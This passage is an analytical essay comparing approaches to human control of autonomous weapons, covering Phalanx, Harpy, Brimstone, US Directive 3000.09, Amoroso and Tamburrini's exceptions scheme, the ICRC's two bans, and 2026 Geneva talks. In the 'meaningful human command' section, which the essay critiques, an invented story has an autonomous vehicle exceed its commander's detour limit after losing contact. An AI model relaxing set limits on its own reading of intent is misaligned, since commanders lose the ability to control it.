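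The simplest limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. The crew can also restrict when and where the weapon attacks. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night, when farmers are at home but enemy tanks may still be operating.

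The crew can also set conditions for recognizing targets. They might require a match from several sensors before the weapon attacks, or load a list of markings it must never strike. The right conditions depend on the terrain. A tank on soft ground causes little vibration, so a weapon that required a match from its vibration sensor might never hit anything there, and the crew would have reason to switch that sensor off.

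Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out its rules, and the "policy loop", in which people write them. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop. In 2015, advisers to the Dutch government described a similar "wider loop". They argued that people remain in this loop, even if nobody can stop the attack after launch, because they set the criteria for targets and decide to launch the weapon with knowledge of the situation.

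Wood even thinks that a person who approves every strike may have less control than one who launches an autonomous weapon. Software that recommends targets gives its answer before the user has judged the case, and the user may defer to it. Wood calls this "will-offloading", as opposed to a "will-extending" weapon, whose user had to think through the targets, the bystanders and the limits in advance. The contrast is useful, but it compares a careless user of one system with a careful user of the other. An officer launching an autonomous weapon can be careless too, for example by copying yesterday's search area into today's mission when tired.

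A larger difficulty is that Wood's test is easy to meet. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun but is using it negligently. If so, a reckless attack can meet the test, and showing that a weapon is under control does not show that anyone should launch it. Wood accepts this and leaves other legal and moral rules to determine whether an attack is permissible. He also assumes that states act in good faith, requires that users can reasonably foresee what the weapon will do, and excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. Whether users can foresee enough is a question of evidence, and it is hardest to answer for weapons that search for their targets.

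One American example of limits on a real weapon is CAPTOR, an encapsulated torpedo mine fielded in 1979 to attack submarines. Work considers the risk of a wrong attack extremely low because the mine lay in deep water, ignored surface ships and listened for a particular type of sound, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s was harder to limit because ships move. If it found nothing at the expected position, it searched the whole area the target could have reached since launch. For example, a ship capable of 30 knots could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of its last known position after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area would be four times as large. The navy never used the missile in combat against ships and has retired it.

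The Pentagon decided not to field a third weapon, LOCAAS, a small missile for hunting mobile ballistic missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. The tests succeeded, but Work reports that defence leaders judged the risk of unintended attacks too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions. A radio link to an operator could have solved the problem, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack. The decision is good evidence that a government can restrain itself without a treaty, although it is only one case.

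### "Meaningful human command"

A newer proposal would give the machine more freedom than Wood does. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with command, an idea they take from "mission command", in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They define control as an operator directly overseeing a machine and being able to intervene. They argue that this wastes the speed of autonomous systems and fails when the enemy jams the radio. Under command, the machine would act by itself within the commander's intent.

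They illustrate this with an invented story about an unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly covered route and orders the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle asks for permission, but its message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander wanted above all to save the soldier. The commander later approves.

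The story is persuasive because the machine is an ambulance. If a loitering munition had orders not to search beyond a river, lost contact, and crossed the river because the commander's general aim was to destroy the enemy's radars, the limit would have failed just when the commander could not intervene. A limit that a machine may relax by interpreting its orders gives much weaker control than the fixed areas and times that Wood relies on. It also requires a machine that can interpret intent. The old British definition of autonomy required this ability, and no weapon in service has it.

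An earlier use of the phrase is closer to Wood's view. Hepworth and colleagues credit it to Devitt, who in 2023 proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care. These would specify in advance the bounded actions a machine may take in a range of situations. Devitt's version could suit weapons in service, since it does not require them to infer what their commander intended.

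### Two hours with Phalanx switched on

In this hypothetical example, a ship is about to pass through a strait within range of anti-ship missiles on the shore, and the captain decides to put Phalanx in automatic mode for the two-hour passage. The example is based on how Phalanx works and on the three forms of control that Horowitz and Scharre identify in such defences: the rules of engagement, the decision to activate, and supervision.

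| Stage | What people decide | What they leave to Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the voyage | Engineers write the rules for recognising a threat. Officials test the gun and accept it into service. Senior commanders issue rules of engagement. | Nothing |
| Before the strait | The captain judges how likely a missile attack is, chooses when to pass through, decides whether to keep the ship's helicopter on deck, and arranges for friendly aircraft to stay away. | Nothing |
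| Setting up the gun | The captain decides whether it may fire at fast boats as well as missiles. The crew sets the band of speeds that counts as a threat. | Nothing |
| Switching on | The captain orders the automatic mode and sets the two-hour limit. | Nothing |
| During the passage | The crew watches the gun and the traffic around the ship, and decides whether to let it run or switch it off. | Which echoes to track, whether an object is on course for the ship, whether its speed fits the band, which object to shoot first, when to fire, and whether the threat has gone |
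| After two hours | The captain orders the gun off or decides to extend the period. | Nothing |

People make about a dozen decisions here, none about a particular missile. A defender of control before launch would not see this as a weakness, because the captain knows the ship, the strait and the threat, and has already decided what counts as a target. On this view, having a person approve each shot would mostly add delay.

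Suppose that after 95 minutes a friendly jet with a broken radio flies low and fast towards the ship. It may fit the speed band, and Phalanx's targeting takes no account of why an aircraft is approaching. The pilot's safety and the soundness of the captain's judgement then depend on the earlier arrangement to keep aircraft away, or on a crew member recognising the jet and switching off the gun within seconds. If the captain had left the gun on for two days, that arrangement would have had many more chances to fail. Permission to fire at boats needs separate thought, because the sea in a strait may be full of fishing boats, while civilian aircraft do not fly at ships the way anti-ship missiles do.

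### The American directive

US Directive 3000.09, which uses the liberal definition of an autonomous weapon, turns this approach into procedure. Designers must ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A US government paper of August 2018 explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, between war at sea and war on land, and between functions of the same weapon.

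The United States deliberately chose the word "judgment" over "control". "Judgment" covers human decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require anyone to operate it by hand. The directive sets broad policies and a process through which senior officials approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including weapons that nobody supervises. Work points out that it is commonly misread as requiring a person to be in or on the loop.

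Under that process, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before the armed forces field it, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Weapons also go through an ordinary legal and technical review.

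Some classes of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, such as most homing missiles
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select objects and not people as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels in the same way, again only against objects
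- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic means against objects, such as radar jamming

The second class describes Phalanx, Trophy and the automatic mode of Patriot almost exactly. A new American version of Harpy would need senior approval because it searches for targets without supervision, and so would a sentry gun that selected people as targets. The exemptions follow the argument from accepted weapons quite closely. The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, or weapons that an operator steers by laser or wire.

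Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's design and testing requirements. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. This is stricter than the arrangement in the wounded-soldier story, in which the vehicle went ahead without an answer. If a weapon's behaviour changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again. Operators need training, an interface they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

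The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". A law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. Earlier laws require it to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and, until the end of 2029, to report annually on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These decisions do not need congressional approval.

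The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgement. Two officials could disagree about whether a loitering munition's nine-hour search allows enough judgement, and the directive would not settle which of them was wrong. The directive's protection comes from the signatures and tests it requires, so it depends on how seriously officials take them.

### What the Pentagon has done in 2026

The January 2023 version of the directive still appears to be in force. In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gives the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive. That deadline passed by the end of September, and no new version seems to have been published. The memorandum also orders a yearly review to keep up with AI, and asks for systems that respect the chain of command. According to the White House's summary, *President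 Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), systems in the field should be "robust, steerable, controllable".

These words would fit either a stricter or a looser directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means.

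The Pentagon's other announcements are mostly about speed. In a January memo it promised "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". On 30 September Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Two days earlier he had signed a memo to speed up the approval of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that he asked for legal reviews within 10 days of the necessary information being received, and stopped the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system.

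Faster approval for a gun that shoots down drones over a base is easy to defend, and the memo leaves the existing rules on using such weapons unchanged. But the case for putting most human judgement before launch relies heavily on reviews, and a reviewer with 10 days is less likely to find a problem.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 10 officials, each working on a different weapon or tool that uses AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps to teach these principles had filled three of its 10 authorised posts.

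The survey covered only 10 of more than 300 projects. Some of the 10 were at an early stage, and most of the officials had taken at least first steps to follow the principles. The principles come from a 2021 memo, not Directive 3000.09, so the survey does not show that anyone broke the directive. The answers about monitoring are still a bad sign, because a commander can set sensible limits only if someone keeps track of how the weapon behaves.

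### Which governments hold this view

The United States, Russia, Israel and Türkiye have all opposed new binding rules on autonomous weapons. On the last day of the Geneva session in September 2026, before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate said that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards, according to the United Nations transcript. She said nobody should read them as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. She added that one paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within "mission parameters previously authorized by a human being", including for self-protection and navigation.

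The first of these points is an objection to a requirement that hardly anyone proposes. Wood quotes Heather Roff, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, as saying that meaningful human control has never meant direct physical control. The remark about mission parameters matters more, because in it a diplomat describes control before launch. The delegate also said that "must" in the text applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. She pointed out that Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out many of the rules on targeting, and repeated that the talks should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It is unclear how far that position will survive the November 2026 agreement to develop a pact.

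The United States and Russia pressed for changes to the text for about 15 hours in a closed session on the last day, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, which relays a Washington Post report. The changes removed requirements that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike and that the weapons function predictably and safely.

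Opposition to the first requirement is consistent with the view that judgement before launch is enough. Opposition to the second is much harder to reconcile with that view, because a commander who sets limits in advance relies on the weapon to behave predictably within them, and the American directive requires tests for this. Washington more likely objects to an international obligation than to the idea itself, but neither the State Department nor the Russian foreign ministry commented.

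A state can accept control before launch and still reject national discretion. The Netherlands has done roughly this. Its advisers came up with the wider loop, and its government has since supported international rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Such rules could specify the limits a commander must set, such as a maximum search time, without requiring anyone to approve each attack.

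### Targets that nobody planned to attack

Horowitz and Scharre describe two kinds of air attack that illustrate a serious problem for control before launch. In a strike on a fixed target, such as an ammunition depot, commanders, lawyers and staff officers may have chosen and approved the target in advance, and the pilot carries out their decision. A target of opportunity, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a wood, appears during the mission, so the pilot or a controller on the ground has to decide quickly and in person.

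Judgement before launch works very well for the depot, because someone has studied the building and its neighbours, and an autonomous weapon sent there would be carrying out a decision about that depot. It works badly for the launcher, because nobody has judged that launcher in that place. Harpy's crew likewise has not judged the particular radar that the weapon will find.

One reply is that the crew can judge the whole area instead of the target. If no houses are near any place where a radar could stand, it does not matter which radar Harpy finds. This works in the deep ocean, as it did for CAPTOR, and probably in an empty desert, but it is much harder on a populated coast.

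A commander can also shrink the search area and shorten the search until the target is almost a planned one, but this makes the weapon less useful militarily. LOCAAS was meant to attack launchers that fire and drive away, and a smaller search area gives them a better chance of being outside it. The tightest limits therefore reduce usefulness most against the mobile targets that make searching weapons attractive.

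Defenders of this view may point out that infantry face unplanned targets all the time. A commander who sends a squad into a building sets only the general rules and has no say over whom each soldier shoots. Horowitz and Scharre rightly use this example to show that human control takes many forms. But each soldier can look at the person in the doorway and decide not to fire, even with only a fraction of a second to do it, and nobody can make that decision when Harpy dives.

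### Rules that a state can rewrite for itself

The other main objection is to national discretion, because a policy that binds only the government that wrote it lasts only as long as that government wants it to. The president's signature on the 2026 memorandum was enough to order a new directive within 90 days, and in the meantime any urgent need can justify waiving the senior review.

A defender can answer that this flexibility is useful because the technology changes faster than treaties. Work emphasises past restraint. Defence leaders gave up LOCAAS after successful tests because they thought it too risky, and the United States has confined its autonomous weapons to tightly prescribed situations. A state can also bind itself more firmly through legislation, as Americans for Responsible Innovation propose. A defence secretary could not repeal such a law, though a future Congress could.

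These replies are somewhat persuasive for the United States, which publishes its directive and reports to Congress, but much less so for other countries. Horowitz and Scharre noted in 2015 that few states had any guidelines on autonomy in weapons, and called the United States a notable exception. According to Scharre, Israel has sold Harpy to Türkiye, South Korea, India and China, and the American directive does not govern how large an area any of them lets the weapon search.

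## The case for human choice of each target, with agreed exceptions

States could agree on a strict common rule and loosen it only by agreement, rather than each judging how much control its own weapons need. Daniele Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, set out a detailed version of this idea in 2021. Under their rule, a person would normally choose every target, and a weapon could have more autonomy only if states had agreed on an exception for that kind of weapon and use.

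Amoroso and Tamburrini both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose strict standard Horowitz and Scharre criticised because Phalanx would fail it. In 2019 the committee published an early version of Amoroso and Tamburrini's proposal, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* By 2020, the two had accepted that a ban on all autonomy in targeting fails to account for weapons that armed forces have long used without controversy, and they proposed the exceptions in response to this criticism.

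### Three roles for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the reasons for wanting human control, work out what a person must be able to do to satisfy them, and arrive at three roles.

The first role is that of a "fail-safe actor", who stops a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or doing excessive harm. They base it on the law of war, which requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and on the way machines fail. Researchers have tricked image-recognition software into mistaking school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a soldier would be unlikely to make. Even if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers overall, it would make different ones, so a person could still catch some of them. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

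This argument is convincing if the person has the time and information to disagree with the machine. Petrov had minutes, while a Phalanx crew has seconds. The ostrich and turtle examples are also weaker evidence than they look, because researchers altered the images and objects on purpose. They show how an enemy might fool a weapon, but not how often it would make such mistakes in ordinary use.

An "accountability attractor" is a person a court can hold responsible if the weapon does something that would be a war crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a commander who could not have foreseen the weapon's error may have had neither.

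The role of "moral agency enactor" ensures that a human makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. It comes from the argument that leaving such decisions to a machine violates human dignity. The role protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so even a weapon that never hit the wrong target would need a person in this role.

Amoroso and Tamburrini require all three roles in every attack, and they test other proposals against this requirement. The Dutch "wider loop" fails because nobody can act as a fail-safe after launch. The lawyer Thompson Chengeta's definition of human control passes easily. It requires a person to make the legal judgement on each attack in real time, the weapon to wait for that person's authorisation, and the operator to monitor the weapon and be able to abort. However, it would prohibit Phalanx and Iron Dome in their automatic modes. Supervision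 with a veto suits those two weapons, but as a general rule it would allow offensive weapons to become so fast that the veto would be ineffective. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that no single level of control suits every weapon.

### The default and its exceptions

The default is L1 or L2, so a person either selects the target or chooses from several that software proposes. It applies to every weapon that no agreed exception mentions. Amoroso and Tamburrini write the exceptions as if-then statements, which they call "bridge rules" because they connect general principles to particular weapons. The "if" part describes three kinds of property:

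- what the weapon does: whether it attacks or defends, whether people planned the target in advance, and whether the target is a person, something with people inside, or an unoccupied object
- where it operates: whether civilians, civilian objects or friendly forces are present, and whether it may meet hostile autonomous machines
- how it works: its sensors and software, and anything that makes it harder to predict, such as loitering, learned decision-making or operating in a swarm

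The "then" part states the level of control. In their example, if a weapon only defends against objects and its surroundings are predictable enough, then operators must supervise its choice of targets and be able to override that choice (L4). Loitering, learning and swarming all count in favour of L1 or L2. They rule out L5 unless the area and time are so narrow that the choice of target can reliably be traced to a person.

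A government that wanted an exception would have to notify the others, state the exception as a rule and give its legal and ethical reasons. The treaty would also require training operators in a weapon's known and likely limits, and designing weapons to give them understandable information about why the machine proposes a target.

This example is very close to the American directive's exemption for supervised defences against objects. However, American officials can approve a weapon outside the exemptions on their own, while this proposal would require other governments to agree.

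In 2021 the ICRC also proposed closer control over weapons that target people than over those that target objects. But it would permit weapons outside its prohibitions, within limits, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid those weapons to choose their own targets until states agreed otherwise.

### Applying the rule to weapons in service

Phalanx and Iron Dome qualify for L4 when their crews use them against incoming shells, rockets and missiles. Both systems are purely defensive, attack only objects, and repeat a small set of programmed actions in fairly uncluttered surroundings. As Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in 2020, requiring approval of every shot would be a serious security risk. It could also lead to civilian deaths, because Iron Dome protects towns.

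The exception should lapse if a crew lets Phalanx fire at boats with people on board, because the crew is then no longer using the gun only against objects. By the same reasoning, having a person approve each shot might be enough on the open sea, but in a strait full of fishing boats the crew would have to choose each target.

The 2020 version extends L4 to vehicle protection systems such as Trophy, except in places with a high concentration of civilians. Since nobody can approve Trophy's shots one by one, a tank crew in a crowded city would have to switch it off. That might protect people in the street, but it would leave the crew much more exposed, because an enemy there can fire from very close range.

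In a planned strike, people have already chosen the target, so the proposal accepts L3. The weapon may find an ammunition depot by itself, but before it attacks, a person must confirm that nothing important has changed, for example that a convoy of refugees hasn't stopped beside the depot. Amoroso and Tamburrini also value L3 where communications are poor, because approving a target needs less bandwidth than choosing one. Approval still needs some bandwidth, so a weapon could not attack if the enemy had completely jammed its link.

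The Super aEgis II targets people, so supervision with a veto is not enough. The proposal allows L3, in which a person approves each shot, but only where there are no civilians, such as in deserts or on the high seas. That person can see whether someone is wounded or surrendering. Amoroso and Tamburrini's example is the Korean demilitarized zone, though sources disagree about whether the gun has ever been deployed there. The air bases that have bought it are a harder case because drivers, cleaners and contractors work on them. The default, that a person chooses each target, would probably apply there, and the gun's password mode, in which an operator fires by hand, might well satisfy it.

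Ordinary fire-and-forget missiles need no exception. The crew selects the target before launch and the missile only follows it, so this is L1.

A salvo is harder to classify. Some missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same vehicle, and a crew can fire several at once at a group of tanks it has identified. Each missile then picks its own tank without human involvement, which looks like L5. Amoroso and Tamburrini classify it as L1 because the order is as precise as "Destroy that specific line of enemy tanks". The crew chose all the targets together, and it hardly matters which missile hits which tank.

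Amoroso and Tamburrini call Brimstone's search mode a borderline case and refuse it an exception. The crew must believe there are targets in the area it assigns, since the missile cannot loiter and would otherwise be wasted, but nobody chooses the vehicle it hits. They note that the Royal Air Force asked for a laser-guided mode when the search-only version did not fit its rules in Afghanistan.

Harpy most clearly fails the default of human choice because it is an offensive weapon that loiters while searching for radars that nobody has picked out. An enemy crew could drive a mobile radar from an empty field to the edge of a school or hospital while Harpy was in the air. Under this policy, armies could use the original model only for very short, narrow searches. Harpy NG's supervised mode is only L4, so the operator would have to choose the radar to meet the default.

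The last column of the table is an inference from how each weapon works.

| Weapon and use | Level required | Property that decides | Effect on present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx and Iron Dome against missiles, rockets and shells | L4, by exception | Only defends, and only against objects | Crews keep the automatic mode |
| Trophy | L4, by exception, away from concentrations of civilians | Civilians nearby | Off in crowded streets |
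| Planned strike on a known target | L3, by exception | People chose the target during planning | Someone must confirm before the attack |
| Super aEgis II | L3, by exception, where there are no civilians; otherwise L1 or L2 | Targets people | Loses its autonomous and supervised modes |
| Ordinary fire-and-forget missile | L1 | Crew chose the target | None |
| Salvo at one identified group of tanks | Counts as L1 | Crew chose the whole group | None |
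| Brimstone in search mode | L1 or L2 | Nobody chose the vehicle | Laser guidance only |
| Harpy | L1 or L2 | Long search for a target unknown at launch | Original model nearly unusable |

### Brimstone and the salvo

In both the salvo and the Brimstone search, a person defines the mission and the missiles work out which vehicles to hit. But the crew firing the salvo has identified a particular group of tanks, while the crew launching the search expects to find some. That difference is a reasonable place to draw the line, and the chair of the Geneva talks drew nearly the same line in 2026 when he explained what "a specific group of targets" meant.

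However, Amoroso and Tamburrini classify the salvo by its mission and Brimstone by its mode. Suppose a reconnaissance drone films six tanks on a road, and two minutes later a crew fires six Brimstones in search mode at a small area around them. This attack is L1 by the reasoning about the salvo, because the crew chose the targets, but L5 by the reasoning about Brimstone, because the missiles chose them.

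Amoroso and Tamburrini could resolve this difficulty with their rule on L5, which allows missions with very narrow limits on area and time. The 2020 version required that such decisions be "entirely and reliably" traceable to a person, but they dropped "entirely" in 2021. The strike on the six tanks would arguably pass the later test. A consistent version of the proposal would therefore allow Brimstone's search mode against an identified group of tanks but forbid it against an area where the crew only suspects there are tanks.

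This repair makes the level depend on what the crew knew, which an outside inspector can't tell from the missile. It also needs a time limit, because an identified group can move. Tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be up to one kilometre from their last known position after two minutes, and up to 10 kilometres after 20.

### Whether uncertainty justifies the default

Amoroso and Tamburrini justify the strict default mainly by uncertainty about what autonomous weapons will do. They borrow the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of control, under which a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not happen without that order. To know that she has this control, she must be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it. Her confidence falls as the picture becomes older and less complete, and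 she loses control of the weapon when the battlefield may differ from the picture in ways that matter. They liken the default to the precautionary principle in environmental law, which favours protective measures while the risk is still uncertain.

The argument supports close control much more in a city than in the deep ocean or an empty desert, where information about the area may stay accurate for hours. Requiring an operator to choose each target also brings uncertainty, because the operator may be tired or cut off by jamming, and a slow defence can let a rocket through. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this for Iron Dome, so they are already comparing the risks of both approaches.

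The default also rules out weapons whose behaviour is well understood. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017), an article from an Australian defence-policy site, points out that requiring a person in the loop would ban widely deployed anti-ship and anti-tank mines as well as guns like Phalanx. Amoroso and Tamburrini's exceptions would allow the guns but not the mines, because nobody chooses or approves the ship or tank that sets off a mine. A country with sea mines would have to give them up or get another exception before joining the agreement.

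A better argument for the default is that it puts the burden of proof on the government that owns the weapon. That government knows how the weapon performed in tests and where it failed, and other governments usually do not. A strict default requires the owner to explain the weapon before using its autonomous mode, whereas if everything is permitted unless a treaty forbids it, outsiders have to discover the problem and then persuade the owner to accept a new rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini come close to this argument when they write that their rule would help against "unilateral, runaway uses" that fall outside the ICRC's proposed bans. The argument holds even if the weapon turns out to be quite predictable.

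### Air defence over a wide area

The exception for defences against objects only partly covers Patriot and Aegis, because they can also attack crewed aircraft. Those attacks target people, so the proposal would require at least L3 for them, and L1 or L2 in airspace with civilian traffic.

Having a person choose each target seems feasible when the targets are aircraft. Patriot's operators can already approve each launch, and an aircraft seen at long range usually leaves more time to decide than a missile about to hit a ship.

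Human choice of each target is harder against missiles and massed attacks. If 60 drones came within a battery's range over five minutes, one operator would have five seconds for each decision. Three operators would have 15 seconds each if they divided the targets perfectly, which is still very little time for radar checks and a radio call.

The reasoning about the salvo could also apply to mass drone attacks. If an operator may choose a whole line of tanks at once, she may also choose a whole formation of incoming drones, provided she has identified that formation and is not simply approving anything that appears. Amoroso and Tamburrini do not propose this, but it would let a person choose the targets in a mass attack without having to make five-second decisions. It would fail against drones arriving singly from several directions, which would need the L4 exception.

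Time pressure therefore makes human choice impossible in some area-defence engagements, but not all. The exception would have to be tied to the type of threat, so it would depend on the radar correctly distinguishing aircraft from missiles. If the computer classifies a friendly jet as a missile, the automatic mode will fire at it under a rule written for uncrewed objects.

Phalanx is hard to reconcile with Amoroso and Tamburrini's principle that a person must fill all three roles in every attack. The Strategist notes that a supervisor with an abort button may be distracted, flooded with data, or dead, and in those cases the gun keeps firing. Phalanx seems acceptable mainly because it shoots at objects in a small and usually empty zone, and because a captain decided to switch it on. The veto adds something, though probably less than the proposal implies. In this case their view is close to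 the view that people exercise control before launch.

### Choosing from a list

Several recent writers doubt that a person at the moment of attack gives as much control as the default assumes. Their criticism applies most strongly to L2, where the person chooses among targets that software has proposed. Amoroso and Tamburrini reject L3 as a general rule because a person who can only accept or refuse a machine's target is prone to automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without enough checking. Yet they trust L2, where the risk may be much the same in practice, because an officer with four ranked suggestions and one minute will probably take the first.

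Wood makes this complaint about software that recommends targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer it with their requirements for training and design. If the software shows the image behind each suggestion and the reasons for its ranking, the officer can check the suggestion. This is a fair answer as long as officers get enough time to check, but the proposal sets no minimum time.

Other critics object to where the proposal places human control. *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, argues that attention to the attack itself neglects the developers who built the weapon and the planner who let it operate in a given area. Amoroso and Tamburrini include design and training in their treaty, but they don't think good decisions early on can replace a decision about the target. Hepworth and colleagues disagree more deeply, because their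 "meaningful human command" would let a machine act within its commander's intent after losing contact, which the default forbids.

Liu and Xu (2025) are stricter still in *Human-controllable AI*. Like Amoroso and Tamburrini, they would match human control to the risk of the task, but they put all autonomous weapons in the highest risk class, where software may only support a human decision. Applied literally, that would end Phalanx's usual mode, which the agreed exceptions allow.

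### Whether states would agree

The proposal requires consensus among states, first on the strict default and then on each exception to it. Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped that the exceptions would make the default easier to accept, because governments worried about losing Phalanx or Iron Dome could have those weapons exempted in the treaty.

In 2021 they doubted that the CCW would act quickly, though they thought the ICRC's call for binding rules might change that. The record since then is discouraging. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the CCW's review conference in November 2026. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that a group of experts has two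 years to do this and will also recommend whether the result should be binding.

South Korea, Japan, Türkiye, Britain, France and Germany shared Russia's preference for a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays The Guardian, while more than 100 states wanted new law. Two months earlier, Russia and the United States had removed from the Geneva text a requirement that a person verify targets identified by AI. That requirement was weaker than L1 or L2, since a person can verify a target that a machine has selected.

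Even if states adopted the default, requiring consensus would make it hard to change. A government hostile to Israel could refuse an exception for Iron Dome, and a new defence against swarms of drones might wait years for approval. Writing the exceptions in terms of properties, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do, reduces the risk of a hostile refusal because no rule has to name a country's weapon, but new defences could still face long delays. States could let a large majority approve exceptions, but a government that expected to lose such votes would have less reason to join.

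Amoroso and Tamburrini also suggest negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul* notes that states agreed the 2008 ban on cluster munitions the same way. There is support for this approach, since 163 states backed a UN resolution in October 2026 calling for negotiations. Such a treaty could adopt the strict default without Russia's consent, but it would bind only the states that joined, so the exceptions would matter mostly to countries that already accept the rule.

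## The case for banning some autonomous weapons and limiting the rest

Amoroso and Tamburrini would hold every weapon to a strict default level of human control until states agreed to loosen it. The ICRC would instead ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and allow the rest within limits. Diplomats call the ICRC's proposal a "two-tier" approach, and many states and the main campaign groups support some version of it.

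From 2015 the ICRC asked states to limit autonomous weapons but did not say whether the limits should be law. In May 2021 it endorsed binding rules and named the two bans (ICRC, 2021). Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (March 2024) included draft treaty wording, and its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gave a longer legal argument.

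### The two bans

One ban in the 2024 draft covers unpredictable weapons. States could not develop, make, keep, transfer or use a weapon unless its user could understand and explain what would trigger it in its normal conditions of use, and could predict and limit its effects.

This ban is narrower than its name suggests, because the ICRC accepts that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable. Harpy would probably be allowed, since its crew knows that only a radar signal sets it off. A weapon whose software kept learning during the attack would probably be banned. A swarm might also be banned if its members together behaved in ways nobody had foreseen.

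It is harder to decide whether to ban or limit drones that use machine learning to recognise vehicles, because their choices may be hard to explain even if their software stays fixed after the last test. The ICRC lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among its likely examples of unpredictable ones, which suggests a wide ban, although it is mainly concerned about software that changes after launch. Scharre told Defense One (2021) that he expected the debate to turn to what "unpredictable" means.

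The other ban would cover anti-personnel autonomous weapons. These are weapons that react to the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase from the law on landmines, or whose target profile represents a person in some other way. A weapon whose camera looks for human shapes would clearly fall under the ban. A munition that homes in on one man's mobile phone probably would too, since the phone represents its owner.

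A gun that cannot fire until an operator approves the shot is not autonomous under the draft, so neither ban applies to it. To prevent sham approval, the ICRC disregards human inputs that do not "materially affect" how the weapon selects or attacks targets. A sentry gun would therefore still fall under the ban if its operator were like the person Horowitz and Scharre describe, who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light comes on.

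### The limits on everything else

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants a combination of limits:

- the weapon may attack only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars
- it may operate only for a limited time and in a limited area
- it may carry out only a limited number of attacks
- its users may activate it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
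- a person must be able to supervise it, step in and switch it off, as far as this is feasible; otherwise it must be able to destroy or disable itself

The limit on targets would change the most. A tank is always a military object, but a van is one only while soldiers are using it. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that targets utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers and hits similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. If an enemy moved its troops in ordinary pickups, an army could attack those pickups only with weapons whose operators choose the target.

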